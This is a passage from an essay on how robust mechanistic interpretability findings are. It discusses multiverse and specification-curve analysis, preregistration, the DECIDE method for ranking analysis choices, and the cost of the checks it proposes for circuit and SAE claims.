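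Lan and colleagues' main example is small networks that learn to combine two permutations into one. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argued instead that the network sorts permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that move the first object to third place". Lan and colleagues write that a third study reconciled the two accounts and found both partially correct.

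In the third study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) more modestly describe their account as a step towards unifying the other two. They found that the matrices in the network shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For permutations of five objects, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors. The permutations that send one of these vectors to another form a coset, which connects the two explanations.

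To test the new account, they turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network without checking every input. The program ran three times as fast as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on permutations of five objects. Neither earlier explanation alone gave a useful guarantee.

Stability checks would probably not have exposed this conflict. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the network has only 14,400 possible inputs. An analyst can use all of them, which leaves no prompt sample to vary. Each earlier team had found something real but left something out, and a demanding test of completeness revealed what they had missed. The coset paper had warned that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have thoroughly tested it.

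### Where multiverse analysis comes from

Mahale borrowed the idea of running every defensible specification from psychology. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed how undisclosed choices in data analysis let researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed running all reasonable specifications and displaying the results together. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, gave the approach its usual name. They observed that each combination of processing choices turns the same raw data into a different dataset for analysis. Economists already had a related method, extreme bounds analysis, which Leamer introduced in 1983 to find the smallest and largest estimates that different models give.

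Studies with many analysts show that the problem is common. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset, and no two teams prepared the data the same way. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger project in which analysts repeated 100 published social science studies at least five times each. Only 34% of the new analyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite one.

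A specification curve sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and lists below each one the options that produced it. The table does the same for eight invented analyses of how much ablating one attention head lowers the logit difference.

| Effect of ablation | Replacement value | Template | Prompt sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Another prompt | A | 2 |
| 0.15 | Another prompt | B | 1 |
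| 0.20 | Another prompt | A | 1 |
| 0.30 | Another prompt | B | 2 |
| 1.10 | Zero | B | 1 |
| 1.20 | Zero | A | 1 |
| 1.30 | Zero | B | 2 |
| 1.40 | Zero | A | 2 |

The results fall into two groups that match the choice of replacement, while the options in the other columns are mixed across both groups, so the choice of replacement accounts for nearly all the spread. The average effect of 0.72 is misleading because none of the eight analyses found an effect close to it. A better reading is that the head writes something the model depends on for every prompt, but little that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts.

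In *Specification curve analysis* (2020), the published version of their paper, Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three findings from two papers and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. One of the papers had claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The reanalysis of that claim used 1,728 specifications, too many to read in one figure, so the published curve shows 250 of them.

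### When poor specifications drown good ones

Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a dispute about how to interpret such results. In 2025, Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications, counted the significant estimates and concluded that findings in political science lack robustness. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified, that some violated the assumptions of the regression, and that the estimates were more stable without them. Other critics have called counting results without regard to their specifications "manufacturing of doubt".

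Poor options do so much damage because the number of combinations multiplies. Suppose an analysis involves three choices with two sound options each, and all eight specifications support the same conclusion. Adding two unsound options to each choice brings the total to 64 specifications, of which only the original eight are sound throughout. If the other 56 split evenly between two conclusions, support for the original one falls from 100% to 56%, although the evidence for it has not changed. An author can also raise the apparent agreement by adding options that make no difference.

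Linde, Sun and Chan point out that the most frequent result in a multiverse is no more likely to be correct than any other. They also quote Steegen and colleagues, who wrote that a multiverse analysis does not imply a threshold for calling an effect robust. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) add that all the specifications must estimate the same or a comparable quantity. Otherwise, some of the spread in results comes from differences in what the specifications estimate.

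All three points apply to Mahale's rule, which sets a threshold for the most frequent statement across ablations and metrics that measure different things. Mahale can partly defend the rule because it tests whether two analysts would file the same statement, not whether the statement is true. But analysts don't choose uniformly from a grid. If most of them keep a library's default settings, they will agree far more often than in Mahale's figures, for a reason unrelated to the model. The rule would be easier to defend if a provider applied it to each question separately, used the ablation and metric that the claim's wording specifies, and varied only the arbitrary choices.

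### Preregistration

Authors who decide which specifications are reasonable after seeing the results can choose the ones that agree. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, therefore recommend that authors publish their list of specifications in advance. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* introduces a tool for this. Linde, Sun and colleagues also want authors to report the specifications that crashed or failed to converge, which published papers usually omit.

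Before the main experiment, Mahale published a timestamped plan that fixed the specifications, the thresholds and the code for the statements. Mahale also drafted one abstract for each possible outcome, and recorded every later deviation from the plan and whether it was decided before or after seeing the affected result.

Preregistration prevents an author from choosing specifications to fit the results, but the planned test can still be misleading. Mahale predicted that the statements would vary more than the circuits' answers did, and the pooled data supported this by a wide margin. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, however, the gap fell short of the planned threshold at six of ten sizes. Readers can see this because Mahale published the breakdown as well as the planned result.

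### Finding the choice that matters most

When a multiverse shows wide variation, analysts often look for the source by fitting a regression that predicts the result from the choices and treating the coefficients as measures of influence. Rewolinski and colleagues show how this can fail. In their example, three yes-or-no choices affect a model's accuracy. Accuracy changes by 5 points depending on whether the first two choices match, and by 4 points depending on the third. Switching either of the first two therefore always changes accuracy by 5 points, but the direction depends on the other. These effects cancel on average, so the regression gives both choices a coefficient of zero and ranks the third one first.

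Their method, DECIDE, compares specifications that differ in only one choice:

Tᵢ = average over b of Var(f(c, b))

Here f is the result, c runs over the options for choice i, and b runs over all settings of the other choices. In the example, the first two choices score 6.25 and the third scores 4, which ranks them correctly. An analyst worried about rare failures can use the range instead of the variance and the maximum instead of the average. On the hurricane data, a regression explained only about half of the variation, so its coefficients were a poor guide there too.

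DECIDE could also be used to measure how much the seed matters in Mahale's study, which the flip rate at a fixed seed does not show. Comparing specifications that differ only in their seed would show how often the statement changes, without requiring new circuits. Many comparisons would be incomplete, though, because more than half of the specifications produced no circuit.

The ranking also depends on which result the analyst is explaining. In Mahale's data, the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounts for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size and the metric for 0.7%, but the metric has the largest effect on the statement. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would standardise the ablation and leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

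### A check for each kind of choice

Most authors will not run a full multiverse. A single targeted check can still expose many fragile claims.

| Choice | Fragile claim | Cheapest useful check | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "These edges are in the circuit and the rest are not" | Rerun with the heads in each layer in reverse order | The order used, the edges found in both runs and those found in one |
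| Baseline or path | "The dark pixels don't matter" | Recompute the scores with a second baseline that is equally free of signal | Both baselines, the path, and any feature whose sign or rank changes |
| Ablation value | "The task depends on this head" | Repeat the ablation with another prompt's activation | Both effects and the counterfactual that each one tests |
| Tie or cut-off | "This feature is the most important" | Compute the standard error of the gaps nearest the cut-off | The scores on either side, the tie-break rule and any unresolved ties |
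| Prompt sample | "This is how the model does the task" | Re-average stored scores over 100 resamples, then test one new template | Mean overlap, circuit sizes, number of prompts and all templates |
| Initialisation | "The model has a feature for this concept" | Train a second SAE with a new seed and look for the latents named in the paper | Both seeds, the matching rule and each latent's closest match |

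Reversing the head order is more informative than shuffling it. If two heads in the same layer are interchangeable, a reversed run keeps the one the first run dropped. A shuffled run switches heads in half of such pairs on average. In the earlier example with ten interchangeable pairs, reversing the order would lower the overlap to 0.33, from the 0.6 typical with shuffling, if the heads in each pair share a layer.

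Training one more SAE with a new seed is a weaker test than training several. A latent that recurs in 5% of runs will almost always be missing from the second SAE, but one that recurs in half of runs has an even chance of reappearing. With three new seeds, the chance that it reappears in all of them falls to one in eight. These checks can be feasible in small studies. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), which examines a model for particle physics data, reports that repeating one ablation experiment on SAEs from two more seeds took 14.4 of the project's 51.1 GPU-hours.

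An analyst can also look for interactions among the edges or latents close to a cut-off threshold. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes a method that tests pairs near the threshold and restores those that matter only together. With a limit of 200 latents, the search took about 24 hours for 2,000 prompts on one GPU, with or without the pair tests. Ablating latents one at a time took about 200 hours.

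### Matching the check to the claim

The claim that a head matters on a given set of prompts needs little support. An analyst can ablate the head on a few hundred prompts and report the average effect, its standard error and the value used to replace the head's output. Backup heads usually make the measured effect too small, so they don't seriously threaten this claim. But they can make an important head look unimportant, so the claim that a head doesn't matter requires ablating it together with its likely substitutes.

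The claim "this circuit can do the task" requires a test on new prompts that keeps only the circuit's edges. It can be true even if other circuits work equally well. The claim "this is the circuit" rules out other circuits, so it requires reruns with other orders and samples, as well as a deliberate search for a circuit with different edges. A failed search still doesn't prove that no alternative exists. Most authors could avoid the extra tests by writing "a circuit" instead of "the circuit".

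Researchers who claim that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of input need to test each circuit on the other kind, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did. Detecting the small differences in overlap between that study's word-frequency bands required two to five extractions per band. Keeping only the edges found in most extractions also raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so repeated runs can improve a circuit as well as test it.

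### What a full set of runs would cost

The extraction pipeline for the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours, an average of 9.8 per circuit. The average is rough because the models range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the total may include the preliminary runs that chose a pruning threshold for each model.

Suppose an analyst faces six choices with three options each. Testing every combination takes 3⁶ = 729 runs, while changing one choice at a time from a default takes 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 runs.

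| Plan | Runs | GPU-hours | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one choice at a time | 13 | 128 | The effect of each choice when the rest stay at their defaults |
| Random sample of specifications | 59 | 579 | With no disagreement, that at least 95% of specifications agree |
| Change up to two choices at a time | 73 | 716 | Also, how pairs of choices interact near the default |
| Cross every option | 729 | 7,154 | Every interaction |

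Like ablating one head at a time, the first plan can miss interactions. If changing only the template or only the ablation preserves the conclusion but changing both reverses it, all 13 runs will support the same conclusion. Testing every pair of changes takes nearly as much work as the original 75-circuit study.

Linde, Sun and colleagues suggest random sampling when running the full set of specifications is impractical. The table gives 59 runs because, if fewer than 95% of specifications supported the conclusion, the chance that 59 random ones would all support it would be below 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. A sample of this size can therefore meet Mahale's strictest tolerance with 95% confidence, but only if every run supports the conclusion.

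Analysts can also save time by reusing each search's results for the choices that apply after it. Mahale planned 18,480 specifications but only 1,540 searches, because each search supplied results for four metrics and three size thresholds. If two of the six choices in the example apply after the search, 81 searches cover all 729 specifications and take about 795 GPU-hours. This works for methods that score edges first, but not for an ACDC threshold, which affects every deletion.

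It is sensible to do the 13 runs first and then cross only the choices that changed the conclusion. If two choices did, they have nine combinations, five of which the analyst has already run, so only four more runs are needed. All 17 runs would take about 167 GPU-hours. This approach could still miss interactions among the other four choices, and the author should say that those were not tested.

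### Thresholds and checklists

Any pass mark introduces another arbitrary cut-off. With a threshold of 0.8, a circuit with a mean overlap of 0.81 would count as stable and one with 0.79 would not, although a new set of prompts could easily reverse their order. This is a good reason for research papers to report the measured value with its uncertainty and omit the verdict. A regulator does need a threshold because it has to accept or reject a filing, but the right one depends on how much harm a wrong explanation could cause, which neither 0.8 nor 1 − α reflects. It also depends on the number of possible statements, since π* can't fall below 0.5 when there are only two.

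A checklist can also give false assurance. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and want their guidelines to be one consideration among many, not a definitive test of a study's quality. Authors may also learn to optimise what the checklist measures. Mahale cites Hsia and colleagues, who found that scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rise without any change in the model's predictions or the explanations. One protection is to run the same checks where they should fail, such as on a model with random weights or with prompts from an unrelated task.

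Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should set only minimal requirements, remain open to revision and earn trust through use before anyone enforces them. This is their reply to researchers who may think it too early for standards or expect them to discourage new methods. The checks in the table are minimal in this sense, since most require only one more run and a few extra numbers. Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models. Researchers who study such models could still publish, but they would have to limit their claims to the specifications they ran.
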